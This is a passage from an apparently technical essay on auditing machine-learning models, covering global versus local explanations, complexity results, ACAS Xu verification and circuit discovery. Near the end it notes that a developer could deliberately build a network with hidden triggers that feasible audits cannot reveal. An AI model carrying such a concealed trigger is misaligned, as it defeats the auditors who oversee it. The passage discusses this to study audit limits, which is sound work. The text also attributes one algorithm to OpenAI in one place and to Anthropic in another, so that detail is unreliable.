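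The digit classifier that Simas examined is a tree with 121 leaves and at most ten tests on any path. Its leaves cover about 4.3 billion inputs. To check that it never outputs "8" when a certain block of the image is blank, an auditor would only need to see whether any leaf labelled "8" allows that block to be blank. Simas asked a harder question, which blocks the tree could do without, and answered it by comparing leaves with different predictions. If the ranges of two such leaves overlap on every block to be kept, then some pair of inputs agrees on all those blocks but gets different predictions. There are at most 7,260 pairs of leaves to compare.

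A random forest has no such list, because its output depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

Symmetry can also produce a small cover. Simas shows that if rearranging the values among the features never changes a model's scores, the model's output depends only on how many features take each value. For twenty yes/no features there are 21 possible counts of "yes", from 0 to 20. The left-or-right model has this symmetry, so 21 runs are enough to show which way it turns on all 1,048,576 inputs. 21 runs are also enough for the controller with twenty safeguards, which needed 184,756 regions when each region had to fix particular features. The auditor must first prove the symmetry, for example from the model's formula, because a sample of inputs can't establish it.

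### The linear pieces of a neural network

Many neural networks also divide their domain into simple pieces. In a ReLU network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any input, each neuron is therefore either on or off. Across all inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network computes a single linear function plus a constant.

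Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give a small example with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and six neurons. The network computes

$$f(x, y) = \max(-y, \min(0, -x))$$

Six neurons have 64 possible on/off patterns, but only seven ever occur. One of them occurs exactly when $x > 0$ and $y > x$, and the output is then $-x$. A set of all inputs that share a pattern is called an activation region, and every possible input belongs to exactly one region.

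These regions give gradient explanations the exact boundary they lacked. A gradient applies throughout its activation region, and together with the output at one point it gives the network's exact formula for that region. Linear programming, a standard and efficient method, can then determine whether the network takes a given action anywhere in the region. Together, the explanations describe the network completely, with no separate proof needed that the regions cover every input.

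The difficulty is the number of regions. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a network with $N$ neurons has at most $2^N$ regions, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

A better limit takes account of the number of inputs. Suppose the network has five inputs and six hidden layers of fifty neurons. The first layer draws at most fifty flat boundaries through a five-dimensional space, which can divide it into no more than

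$$\sum_{i=0}^{5} \binom{50}{i} = 2{,}369{,}936$$

pieces. Each later layer can divide every existing piece into at most that many again, a way of counting that *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes. Over six layers the limit is about 1.8 × 10³⁸, which is much smaller than 2 × 10⁹⁰ but still far too many regions to list.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proved that the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. Average networks may be simpler, because the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, according to a result by Hanin and Rolnick cited in the 2020 paper. Counting regions exactly is demanding even for tiny networks. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) did so for digit classifiers with just 22 hidden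 neurons.

An auditor may not even be able to find out how long the list would be. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard. With two or more hidden layers, even telling whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. The count also depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in the literature, which give their small example three, four, five or seven regions.

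Individual regions are usually fairly simple. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, however large the network is. A program can therefore move easily from one region to the next, but there are too many regions to visit them all. Practical verification methods instead prove a claim for many regions at once.

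### Dividing the inputs of a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. An early version stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and a prototype replaced this with 45 ReLU networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers of fifty neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no need to turn) and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The ACAS Xu networks were a standard test for early verification programs. The results below date from 2017 to 2022 and don't show what present tools can do.

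Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered this insufficient to prove that the networks had no faults, because the inputs vary continuously and errors could lie between the tested points. Their program, Reluplex, proved two claims for 42 of the networks, both stating that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. Neither claim specifies which way the aircraft should turn, so the proofs did not have to explain each turn.

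Reluplex searches for an input that would violate the claim. When it can't make progress, it picks a neuron and considers the inputs that turn that neuron on separately from those that leave it off. Every input belongs to one case or the other, so the cases always form a cover. In the worst case, 300 neurons would lead to $2^{300}$ cases, but in practice, fixing the state of about a tenth of the neurons often determined the rest. Across all 42 networks, the first claim took 52,080 splits and about eight hours, and the second took 23,940 splits and about three and a half hours. For another property, Reluplex ran out of time on four of the 45 networks. For a further one, it found counterexamples in 35 networks, though Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable.

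In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) divided the inputs instead of the neurons' states. Their program, ReluVal, computes a range that is certain to contain the network's output for every input in a region. If the range is too wide to prove the claim, ReluVal halves the region and tries again on each half.

They illustrate the idea with a toy network whose steering angle must not exceed 20. Its inputs are a distance $x$ between 4 and 6 and an angle $y$ between 1 and 5. One neuron computes $2x + 3y$, another computes $x + y$, and the output, which is the steering angle, is the first minus the second. The first neuron is at most 27 and the second is at least 5, so a crude upper bound on the output is 22. The output can't reach 22, because the first neuron is highest when $x$ and $y$ are large and the second is lowest when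 they are small. Splitting the range of $y$ at 3 gives an upper bound of 21 − 5 = 16 for the lower half and 27 − 7 = 20 for the upper half. Neither bound exceeds 20, and the two halves cover all the inputs, so the claim is proved.

On the ACAS Xu networks, ReluVal proved one property in about four hours that Reluplex had left unresolved after more than five days. ReluVal also guards against rounding errors, which Wang and colleagues found had made Reluplex report some false counterexamples. It rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true output always stays inside the computed range.

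Splitting can also show where a claim stops being true. In one test, Wang and colleagues fixed four of the inputs and varied only the distance, from 400 to 10,000 feet. The network was supposed to advise a strong right turn throughout. ReluVal divided this range into 262,144 pieces and proved 163,915 of them safe. It found violations beyond about 6,402 feet, so an auditor can't prove the original claim but can use the same pieces to prove that it holds up to that distance.

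In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) covered the entire input space of a simpler system. They built forty small networks inspired by ACAS Xu, with three inputs each, and divided the input space into 74.1 million cells. For every cell and network, they used ReluVal to check whether the network could give each of the five possible pieces of advice. These 14.8 billion checks took 227 hours of processor time.

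The number of inputs limits this approach. Wang and colleagues prove that if every input's range is cut into $N$ equal parts, the computed output range is wider than the true one by less than a constant divided by $N$. Halving that limit takes twice as many parts per input, which multiplies the number of cells by 8 for three inputs, by 32 for five, and by $2^{784}$ for the 784 pixels of a small image. ReluVal reduces the work by splitting the most influential inputs first, but the number of cells can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

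Wang and colleagues also tested an image classifier of that size. For 721 of 1,000 digit images, they proved that changing every pixel by up to two brightness levels could not change the classification. Each proof is a local explanation that holds throughout an exactly defined region of images. But a pixel has 256 brightness levels and each region includes at most five of them per pixel, so covering all possible 784-pixel images would require at least $(256/5)^{784}$ regions, or about 10¹³⁴⁰.

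### From single decisions to collisions

The ACAS Xu proofs cover every input in a stated range, but each concerns only one piece of advice. Aircraft receive new advice every second, and whether they collide depends on the whole sequence of advice and on how they move in between. The claim that the aircraft never collide therefore covers a different domain, which is every course an encounter could take.

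Julian and Kochenderfer used their cells to prove a claim of this kind. They started with every cell in which an encounter could begin, worked out which advice the networks might give there, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach a second later. They repeated this until no new cells appeared. None of the cells reached contained a near mid-air collision, which they defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with too little vertical separation. The proof assumed that both aircraft flew almost exactly as expected. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slightly larger deviations in the turn rates, they could no longer prove the original networks safe, and with position errors of up to 5% they could not prove safety at all. A failed proof doesn't show that a collision is possible, because the method treats any advice that could occur somewhere in a cell as possible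 everywhere in it.

Collisions were possible with the ACAS Xu prototype. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near mid-air collisions to see whether an encounter could start at a safe distance and end in one. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice immediately, and an intruder that flew in a straight line. They first rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid to get a finite number of cases. When the rounded system failed, they refined the grid until they found collisions in the original, unrounded system.

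## Whether global explanations are harder to compute than local ones

The proofs about collision avoidance needed so many checks because each one covered only a small part of the domain. A single global explanation would cover all of it. It has to hold for every input, but whether that makes it harder to compute than an explanation of one decision depends on the model. For a neural network, finding the smallest global sufficient reason belongs to an easier complexity class than finding the smallest sufficient reason for a single decision.

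### Counting quantifiers

"For all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) are quantifiers, and a question's complexity class depends largely on how often it switches between them. A single ∃ gives an NP question, a single ∀ gives a coNP question, and an ∃ followed by a ∀ gives a Σ₂ᵖ question. The reverse order, as in "does every case have an object that passes?", gives Π₂ᵖ ("pi-two-p"), which contains the negation of every Σ₂ᵖ question. Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind count as one, because "for all $x$ and for all $z$" means the same as "for all pairs $(x, z)$".

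The table below applies this to neural networks with several layers and yes/no inputs. The results about features come from Bassan and colleagues' 2024 comparison of local and global explanations. The results about neurons come from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025). A circuit here is a set of neurons that remains when all the others are removed.

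| Question | Form | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network never take action $a$? | ∀ input | coNP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason for this decision? | ∀ values of the other features | coNP-complete |
| Is this set a global sufficient reason? | ∀ pairs of inputs | coNP-complete |
| Does this decision have a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | ∃ set, ∀ values of the other features | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
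| Does the network have a global sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | ∃ set, ∀ pairs of inputs | coNP-complete |
| Can a circuit of at most $k$ neurons match the network on this input? | ∃ circuit | NP-complete |
| Can a circuit of at most $k$ neurons match it on every input? | ∃ circuit, ∀ input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The first row is hard because ReLU networks can evaluate logical formulas. If 1 stands for "yes" and 0 for "no", then $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ computes "$x$ and $y$", and $1 - x$ computes "not $x$". Combining these operations turns any logical formula into a network of about the same size. If the network deletes exactly when the formula is false, then checking that it never deletes is the same as checking that the formula is a tautology, which is coNP-complete.

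Only the fifth row breaks the pattern. Its question is no harder than "never deletes", even though its form suggests Σ₂ᵖ, because an auditor doesn't have to search for the right set of features.

### Trees, weighted sums and networks

Bassan and colleagues asked five questions, each in a local and a global version, about three kinds of model: free binary decision diagrams, linear models (perceptrons), and ReLU networks with hidden layers. Free binary decision diagrams generalise decision trees by letting branches rejoin, but no path tests the same feature twice. Linear models add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold.

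Two of the questions are about single features. A feature is necessary for a decision if every sufficient reason for that decision contains it, and redundant if no minimal sufficient reason does. It is globally necessary or globally redundant if the same holds at every input. The counting question is what share of inputs keep the same output when certain features are held fixed.

Each cell gives the complexity class of the local question, then that of the global one. Every problem whose class is not P is complete for its class. Earlier work, much of it by Barceló and colleagues, had established the complexity of most of the local questions.

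| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P, P | P, coNP | coNP, coNP |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | NP, P | P, coNP | Σ₂ᵖ, coNP |
| What share of inputs keep the output? | P, P | #P, #P | #P, #P |
| Is this feature redundant? | coNP, P | coNP, coNP | Π₂ᵖ, coNP |
| Is this feature necessary? | P, P | P, P | P, coNP |

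For decision diagrams, the global version is easier to compute than the local one in two rows of the table and never harder. The reverse is true for linear models, where the global version is harder in two rows and never easier. For networks, it is easier in some rows and harder in others.

For neural networks, necessity is the property that is harder to check globally than locally. Bassan and colleagues prove that a feature is necessary for a decision exactly when changing it alone can change the output. With yes/no features, an auditor can test this by flipping the feature and running the network once more. A feature is globally necessary when flipping it changes the output at every input. Every feature is globally necessary in the model that turned left or right depending on whether an even number of its inputs were "yes", but none is in the four-input controller.

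Redundancy, by contrast, is easier to check globally than locally, which affects audits for bias. In the admissions program, Lisa's grades and exam result were enough to admit her, but hometown appeared in another minimal reason for the same decision. If a neural network made these decisions, checking whether hometown is absent from every minimal reason for Lisa's admission would be Π₂ᵖ-complete. Checking whether hometown never affects anyone's admission, which matters more to an auditor, would only be coNP-complete.

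Linear models are networks without hidden layers, so comparing the last two columns also shows how hidden layers affect difficulty. Hidden layers make three of the local questions harder: checking a sufficient reason, finding a small one and recognising a redundant feature. The global versions of those questions are coNP-complete with or without hidden layers.

### Why the minimal global reason is unique

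Local explanations can constrain global ones. Bassan and colleagues prove that every global sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason for every decision. Otherwise, one could change the output while holding every feature in the global reason fixed. Ignatiev and colleagues had found a similar relation between the reasons for a single decision, but Bassan and colleagues' result combines reasons from different inputs.

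For the four-input controller, explaining the deletion is enough to show that a global sufficient reason has to contain all four features, because each feature alone is a contrastive reason for that decision. An auditor who knew only the reasons for decisions not to delete might need several of them to reach the same conclusion.

The relation also holds with the two kinds of reason swapped. A global contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed to alter the output from any starting input. It must share a feature with every sufficient reason for every decision. For example, the controller with twenty safeguards deletes the files exactly when fewer than ten are on. Any eleven safeguards form a global contrastive reason, because turning them all off leaves at most nine on, which causes deletion, and turning them all on prevents it. Someone who controlled eleven safeguards could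 therefore always decide whether the files survived. Controlling ten would not be enough, because the other ten might all be on, which would prevent deletion.

There can be many minimal global contrastive reasons, as in this example, but only one minimal global sufficient reason. The proof shows that if $S_1$ and $S_2$ are both global sufficient reasons, so are the features they have in common. Simas gives a short version. Take two inputs $x$ and $y$ that agree on every feature in both sets, and build a third input $t$ from them:

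$$t = (x_{S_1}; \, y_{\bar S_1})$$

This input agrees with $x$ on all of $S_1$, so $f(t) = f(x)$. It also agrees with $y$ on all of $S_2$, because each feature in $S_2$ either lies outside $S_1$, where $t$ has the same values as $y$, or lies in both sets, where $x$ and $y$ are the same. So $f(t) = f(y)$, and therefore $f(x) = f(y)$, which means that the shared features alone determine the output.

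There can be only one minimal set, because the features shared by two different minimal sets would form a smaller one. It consists of exactly those features that can change the output by themselves at some input. An auditor can therefore test the features one at a time, in any order, by checking whether changing each one alone always leaves the output the same. For a network with 300 features, this takes 300 queries to a verifier, each a coNP question.

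It also explains why the fifth row of the first table belongs to coNP. If a network has no global sufficient reason with ten features or fewer, a short proof can list eleven features, each with a pair of inputs showing that it matters. With a limit of zero features, the question is whether the output is always the same. Simas proves that even this case is coNP-complete for models described by logical circuits. For a controller that either deletes or doesn't, answering this question and then running the controller once would show whether it ever deletes.

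Bassan and colleagues illustrate their theorem with three contrastive reasons, {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and give {2, 4} as the smallest set that shares a feature with each. The set {1, 4} would do equally well, which seems to contradict uniqueness, but no model defined on all combinations of inputs could have only these three contrastive reasons. If changing features 1 and 2 together changes the output, then changing them one at a time must change it at one of the two steps. So feature 1 or feature 2 is a contrastive reason by itself at some input.

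Sufficient reasons for a single decision lack this property. Suppose a controller refuses to delete if a person has approved the operation, or if the operation runs in a sandbox and has no urgent flag. For a request that meets all three conditions, {*approved*} and {*sandbox*, *urgent*} are both sufficient reasons. They share no features, and the empty set isn't a sufficient reason. The result therefore depends on the order in which an auditor tests the features. An auditor who releases *approved* first ends up with the other two features and misses the smaller explanation. To be sure of finding the smallest, the auditor may have to compare a number of sets that grows exponentially with the number of features. In a neural network, each comparison also needs a verifier.

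In a decision diagram, checking one set is easy, and the local problem is NP-complete only because there are so many sets to check. The global problem is in P because a program can compare pairs of leaves, as Simas did with the digit classifier.

### Why linear models go the other way

Linear models are easy to explain locally because each feature contributes separately to the total. Suppose a controller deletes when its score is above 0, and approval contributes −6, a sandbox −4, an urgent flag +3 and the keyword +2. For a request with approval and nothing else, {*approved*} is a sufficient reason for not deleting, because the highest score possible with approval is −6 + 3 + 2 = −1, which is still below 0.

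Finding the smallest reason is nearly as simple. With no features fixed, the highest possible score is 5. Fixing *approved* at "yes" lowers this maximum by 6, fixing *urgent* at "no" lowers it by 3, and fixing *keyword* at "no" lowers it by 2. A program fixes the features in order, starting with the largest effect, until the highest possible score no longer leads to deletion. Here it needs to fix only *approved*.

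A global question isn't about a particular request, so the fixed features could have any values. To find out whether the keyword ever matters, the auditor needs to know whether the other features can produce a score just low enough for the keyword to change the outcome. In this controller they can, since a request with none of them scores 0. With many features, finding such a combination resembles subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target.

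Bassan and colleagues turn this resemblance into a proof. Given whole numbers $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and a target $T$, they build a linear model whose first $n$ features have those numbers as weights. They add a feature with weight ½ and set the threshold at $T + ¼$. If the chosen numbers add up to exactly $T$, the extra feature lifts the total from just below the threshold to just above it. Otherwise, the total is at least ¾ away from the threshold with or without the extra feature, so that feature doesn't affect the output. So the first $n$ features are a global sufficient reason exactly when no selection of the numbers adds up to $T$.

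For example, if the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 13 and the target is 16, the extra feature matters, because 3 + 13 = 16. If the target is 17, no selection of the numbers adds up to it, so the extra feature never affects the output, even though its weight isn't zero. An auditor who reads the weights of a linear admissions program could therefore find a nonzero weight on gender in a program whose decisions never depend on gender. A weight of zero, however, does prove that the feature has no effect.

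Checking whether any total is near the threshold is hard only when the weights have many digits. If a model has 300 features whose weights are whole numbers from 0 to 255, no total exceeds 76,500. A program can list every total the features can reach, adding one feature at a time, and then look for one near the threshold. So a linear model with coarsely rounded weights is easy to explain globally too.

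For linear models, checking the claim "never deletes" is much easier than checking the global explanation. Confirming that a feature never matters is coNP-complete, but the auditor can settle the safety claim with one run, by giving every feature the value that raises the score most and checking whether the result passes the threshold. In the controller above, that input has no approval, no sandbox, an urgent flag and the keyword. It scores 5, which means the controller can delete, so the claim is false.

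### Excluding some inputs

The uniqueness proof builds the input $t$ by combining parts of two other inputs, so $t$ may fall outside the domain if the domain excludes some combinations. In Simas's vehicle controller, for example, either hazard sensor alone is enough to determine when to brake if the only allowed inputs are 00 and 11. Taking the first sensor's value from 00 and the second's from 11 gives 01, which is not allowed, so the proof doesn't show that the features shared by the two single-sensor sets are enough. They aren't, because the sets share no features and the controller couldn't tell when to brake without any sensor.

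With several minimal sets to choose from, the auditor has to search again. Simas classifies the problem of finding a global sufficient reason of limited size for three kinds of domain:

| Input domain | Minimal global sufficient reasons | Finding one of limited size |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of feature values | Exactly one | coNP-complete |
| Only the combinations that a given rule allows | Possibly many | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
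| An explicit list of inputs | Possibly many | NP-complete |

The proof for the middle row starts with a logical question of the form "is there a choice of $z$ that makes the formula true for every $x$?". For each yes/no choice in $z$, Simas gives the model two blocks of features, one standing for "yes" and the other for "no". The allowed inputs include pairs that require different outputs and differ in just one feature from each block. To tell all these pairs apart, a set must contain at least one complete block for each choice. The size limit leaves room for only one per choice, so any set that fits encodes a particular $z$. The remaining allowed inputs test whether the formula is true for every $x$. The construction works only because the rule excludes most combinations. On a full domain, the set would have to include every feature that ever mattered.

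An explicit list of inputs looks easiest, because it contains no unseen inputs and a program can check a proposed set of features by comparing rows. The remaining difficulty is choosing the set. A greedy program, which keeps adding the feature that separates the most conflicting rows, finds a set that is larger than the minimum by at most a logarithmic factor. Simas proves that no fast method can come close to that guarantee for a model described by a circuit on the full domain, unless P equals NP.

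Background knowledge about which inputs can occur can thus make computation harder, depending on the claim. It can shorten explanations, but it can also move the search for the shortest one from coNP to Σ₂ᵖ. Checking the claim "never deletes" stays in coNP as long as a program can quickly check whether an input is allowed, because a single allowed input that leads to deletion is still a short refutation.

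Complexity increases similarly when an auditor has to find a condition under which a model is predictable. Suppose the auditor chooses ten features of a large controller and asks whether any setting of them fixes the output. Simas proves that this question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even on the full domain, although checking one proposed setting is only a coNP question. Claims of the form "never deletes unless $C$ holds" are therefore easier to check when the developer states $C$ than when the auditor has to discover it.

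### Fast global explanations and what they rest on

Bassan and colleagues (2026) prove that some global explanations can be computed in polynomial time, even for neural networks. These explanations use the relaxed definition, which requires a set of features to fix the output only with an average probability of at least $\delta$.

The method starts with all the features. At each step it removes the feature whose removal lowers the average score least, and it stops when any further removal would bring the score below $\delta$. With 300 features, this requires calculating the score at most 45,150 times. The result is minimal, meaning that no feature or group of features can be dropped from it, though a different set might be smaller.

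That guarantee depends on the global score never falling when more features are held fixed, but the score for a single decision can fall. Suppose the four-input controller receives a request with approved = no, sandbox = yes, urgent = yes and keyword = yes, and doesn't delete. With no features fixed, a random input gets the same output with probability 15/16. Fixing *approved* at "no" lowers the probability to 7/8, because it excludes the half of the inputs on which the controller never deletes. A set can therefore fail the threshold while a smaller set inside it passes, so a program that removes features one at a time may stop too early.

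The global average also includes the safe half. With no features fixed, two random inputs get the same output with probability about 0.883. Fixing *approved* splits the domain in two. The probability is 1 where approval is given and about 0.781 where it isn't, so the average rises slightly to 0.891. Splitting a group of inputs never lowers this average, because the pieces are on average at least as uniform as the whole.

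The speed of the method depends on how quickly a program can calculate the score. Bassan and colleagues identify two favourable cases:

| Model | Distribution of inputs | Minimal global reason | Minimal reason for one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Features independent of one another | Polynomial time | No polynomial-time method unless P = NP |
| Neural network or forest | A fixed data set | Polynomial time | No polynomial-time method unless P = NP |

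They also show that a greedy method can approximate the smallest global contrastive reason on a fixed data set. If the features are independent, the reason it finds is larger than the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. For a single decision, no fast method can guarantee any limit on the error unless P equals NP, even if the data set contains only one input.

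It is a little misleading to call the second row of the table a result about neural networks, because the program runs the network once on each input in the data set and then works only from the recorded outputs. Those outputs could just as well have come from a forest or a person. Two networks that agree on the data set would get the same explanation, even if one of them deletes files on an input outside it. The result for decision trees does cover every input, but it weights each one by its probability, so a rare deletion barely affects the score. Neither result contradicts the coNP-completeness of checking "never deletes", because neither method determines whether a model ever deletes files.

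### Small circuits for one input and for every input

For circuits, global explanations are again harder to compute than local ones. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are removed. Checking this for one input takes one run of the circuit and one of the network, whereas even a local sufficient reason must hold for all values of the other features. The local question about circuits therefore has only one quantifier, and the global question adds a second, over all inputs.

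There is also no unique minimal circuit that would remove the need to search. Suppose two neurons do the same job and the network needs only one of them. A circuit can leave out either neuron but fails if it leaves out both. The uniqueness proof combined two inputs into a third, and that step does not show that two circuits can be combined.

Adolfi and colleagues classify many other questions of this kind, though some of their results are partial. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in NP, and "coNP-hard" is the equivalent for coNP.

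| Question about a network's neurons | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can at most $k$ neurons reproduce the output? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most $k$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |
| Is there a set of at most $k$ neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
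| Which sufficient circuit has at least one neuron it can't lose? | P | Unknown |

The last row describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. An auditor can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last neuron removed. The resulting circuit works and can't lose that neuron, but it may contain others it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated methods, which also remove one component at a time, tend to find circuits of this kind rather than the smallest ones.

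They also suggest that the gap between the two columns partly explains why some circuits match a network on test data and then fail on other inputs. Assuming the classes differ, the gap does explain why no fast method can guarantee a small circuit that works on every input. But a circuit could fail even if finding a better one were easy, because nobody tested it on other inputs.

A program can efficiently translate the NP-complete questions about one input into satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT, which SAT solvers can often solve quickly even when the formulas are very large. The version for all inputs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and has no efficient translation of this kind unless NP equals Σ₂ᵖ. An auditor could use a solver to propose a circuit, search for an input on which the circuit fails, and repeat, but this might take an enormous number of rounds.

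Adolfi and colleagues also asked whether the problems become manageable when some quantity stays small. Trying every set of $k$ neurons in a network of $N$ neurons takes about $N^k$ attempts, and with 10,000 neurons there are about 3 × 10³³ sets of ten. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in a time of the form

$$g(k) \cdot N^c$$

where $c$ doesn't depend on $k$. The cost may then grow very fast with $k$, but a larger network is no great obstacle. Finding small sufficient circuits is "W[1]-hard", which researchers take as strong evidence that no such method exists. This remains true if the network has few layers and small weights and the circuit itself is small. Approximation doesn't help either, since Adolfi and colleagues rule out five kinds of approximate method under standard assumptions.

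Their methods also strengthen an earlier result about input features. Finding a small sufficient reason for one decision is NP-hard even in a network with a single hidden layer, so keeping a network shallow doesn't make its decisions easy to explain.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

These classifications don't establish how long a computation must take. If P equals NP, every question in the tables except the counting ones has a polynomial-time method. Whether P equals NP is unknown, so the difficulty is an assumption, though most researchers accept it.

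Until October 2026, many researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to say how much time was needed. Its "strong" version made a more precise claim about formulas with longer clauses. Both are false. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses:

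$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Arguments that rely on the hypothesis to show that an explanation takes exponential time therefore fail. This includes arguments about counting questions, since Anthropic's algorithm also counts solutions. The completeness results still stand because they compare problems with one another and don't depend on the hypothesis.

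One argument for the meaning of W[1]-hardness did rely on it. The standard W[1]-hard problem is $k$-clique, which asks whether a network of $n$ people contains $k$ who all know one another. The obvious method tries every group of $k$ people, which takes about $n^k$ steps. Fortnow recalls that if the hypothesis were true, no method could run in time

$$g(k) \cdot n^{o(k)}$$

for any computable function $g$. That would have ruled out fixed-parameter tractable methods for $k$-clique and for every other W[1]-hard problem, including the search for small circuits. Such methods may still not exist, and nobody has found one for $k$-clique, but the claim now needs other support. The most direct is the assumption that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, which the refutation leaves open.

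It would also be a mistake to conclude that proving "never deletes" now takes less than exponential time in the number of inputs. Fortnow reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that any procedure which guesses an answer and checks it in $T$ steps has a counterpart without guessing that takes

$$2^{O\left(T (\log\log T)^3 / \sqrt{\log T}\right)}$$

steps. To search for a deletion, one would guess an input and run the network on it, so $T$ includes the time to run the network. If a network has 300 inputs and a million weights, $T$ is at least a million. Trying all $2^{300}$ inputs would take far less time than this bound allows.

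Practical tools will not change either. Szeider's calculation showed that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any formula a computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, November 2026), Fortnow considered whether an improved version might help solve such problems in practice, and predicted that it would never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the search method behind modern SAT solvers.

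### Worst cases and trained networks

A complexity class describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with their size. A particular model may be far easier to analyze than those cases, so complexity classes do not, as Simas notes, predict running times for individual models. For example, proving that a network never gives some output is coNP-complete in general, but Reluplex proved such claims for dozens of ACAS Xu networks within hours.

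Models are easier to audit when their structure limits how features interact. Simas's method tests whether a set of features is a global sufficient reason by searching for two inputs that agree on those features but give different outputs. If the model consists of small local checks arranged in a tree, a program can solve each small group of checks and pass the result along the tree. An example is a device that accepts a configuration only if each part is compatible with the part above it. With a fixed number of branches at each point, the work grows only in proportion to the size of the tree, even though the number of possible inputs grows exponentially. The work does grow exponentially with the size of the largest group.

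Sometimes even less work is needed. Simas describes a version of the vehicle controller with six additional diagnostic sensors that don't appear in any of its score formulas, so reading the formulas is enough to prove that all six are irrelevant. These shortcuts rarely work for a fully connected neural network. Every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, so the groups are as large as the layers, and a feature with no effect on the output usually still has nonzero weights.

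Training might still produce networks that are easier than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because methods for finding circuits often give results that disagree with one another or fail to match the network. But these methods are fast approximations, and their failure doesn't show that a slower exact method would fail on the same network. The successes with ACAS Xu are also inconclusive, since those networks have only five inputs and 300 hidden neurons.

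An auditor also has to consider who made the model. The hard cases in these proofs are networks designed to encode a difficult logical problem, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce them. A developer who wanted to hide a behaviour, however, would have a reason to build one. Hidden triggers that no feasible number of queries can reveal are an example of a deliberately hard case, and an auditor could learn little about them from a record of quick proofs on honestly trained networks.

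## What explanations of a network's internal parts can support

Even if no feasible number of queries would reveal a hidden trigger, an auditor with access to the network's weights can examine its internal parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe a network's computation in terms people can follow. Some look for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. Others look for internal features, patterns of activity that seem to stand for something, such as the state of Texas. Knowing the mechanism could in principle show what a network does on inputs nobody has tried, so this kind of explanation looks better suited to "never" claims than explanations of single decisions are. How much such an explanation can support depends on how researchers have checked it against the network.

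### How researchers find and test a circuit

The search for a circuit starts with a behaviour and a set of inputs that show it. Researchers then remove the network's parts (neurons, image filters or attention components) one at a time, and leave a part out if the rest still produces nearly the same output. To remove a part, they replace its normal activity with another value, such as zero or its average over a data set, which is called patching. The parts that remain at the end are the circuit. Finding the smallest circuit is intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it.

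The usual test compares the circuit with the full network on a set $X$ of inputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define the error of a circuit $C$ as the share of those inputs on which the two disagree:

$$\text{error}(C) = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}[f_C(x) = f(x)]$$

An error of zero on $X$ does not guarantee that a circuit matches the network on inputs outside $X$, and the same limit applies to any check on a data set. If the four-input controller were a neural network, a circuit containing only the part that reads *approved* would match it on the whole year of approved requests, but would leave out the parts that determine whether it deletes when approval is missing.

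### Circuits that hold throughout a region

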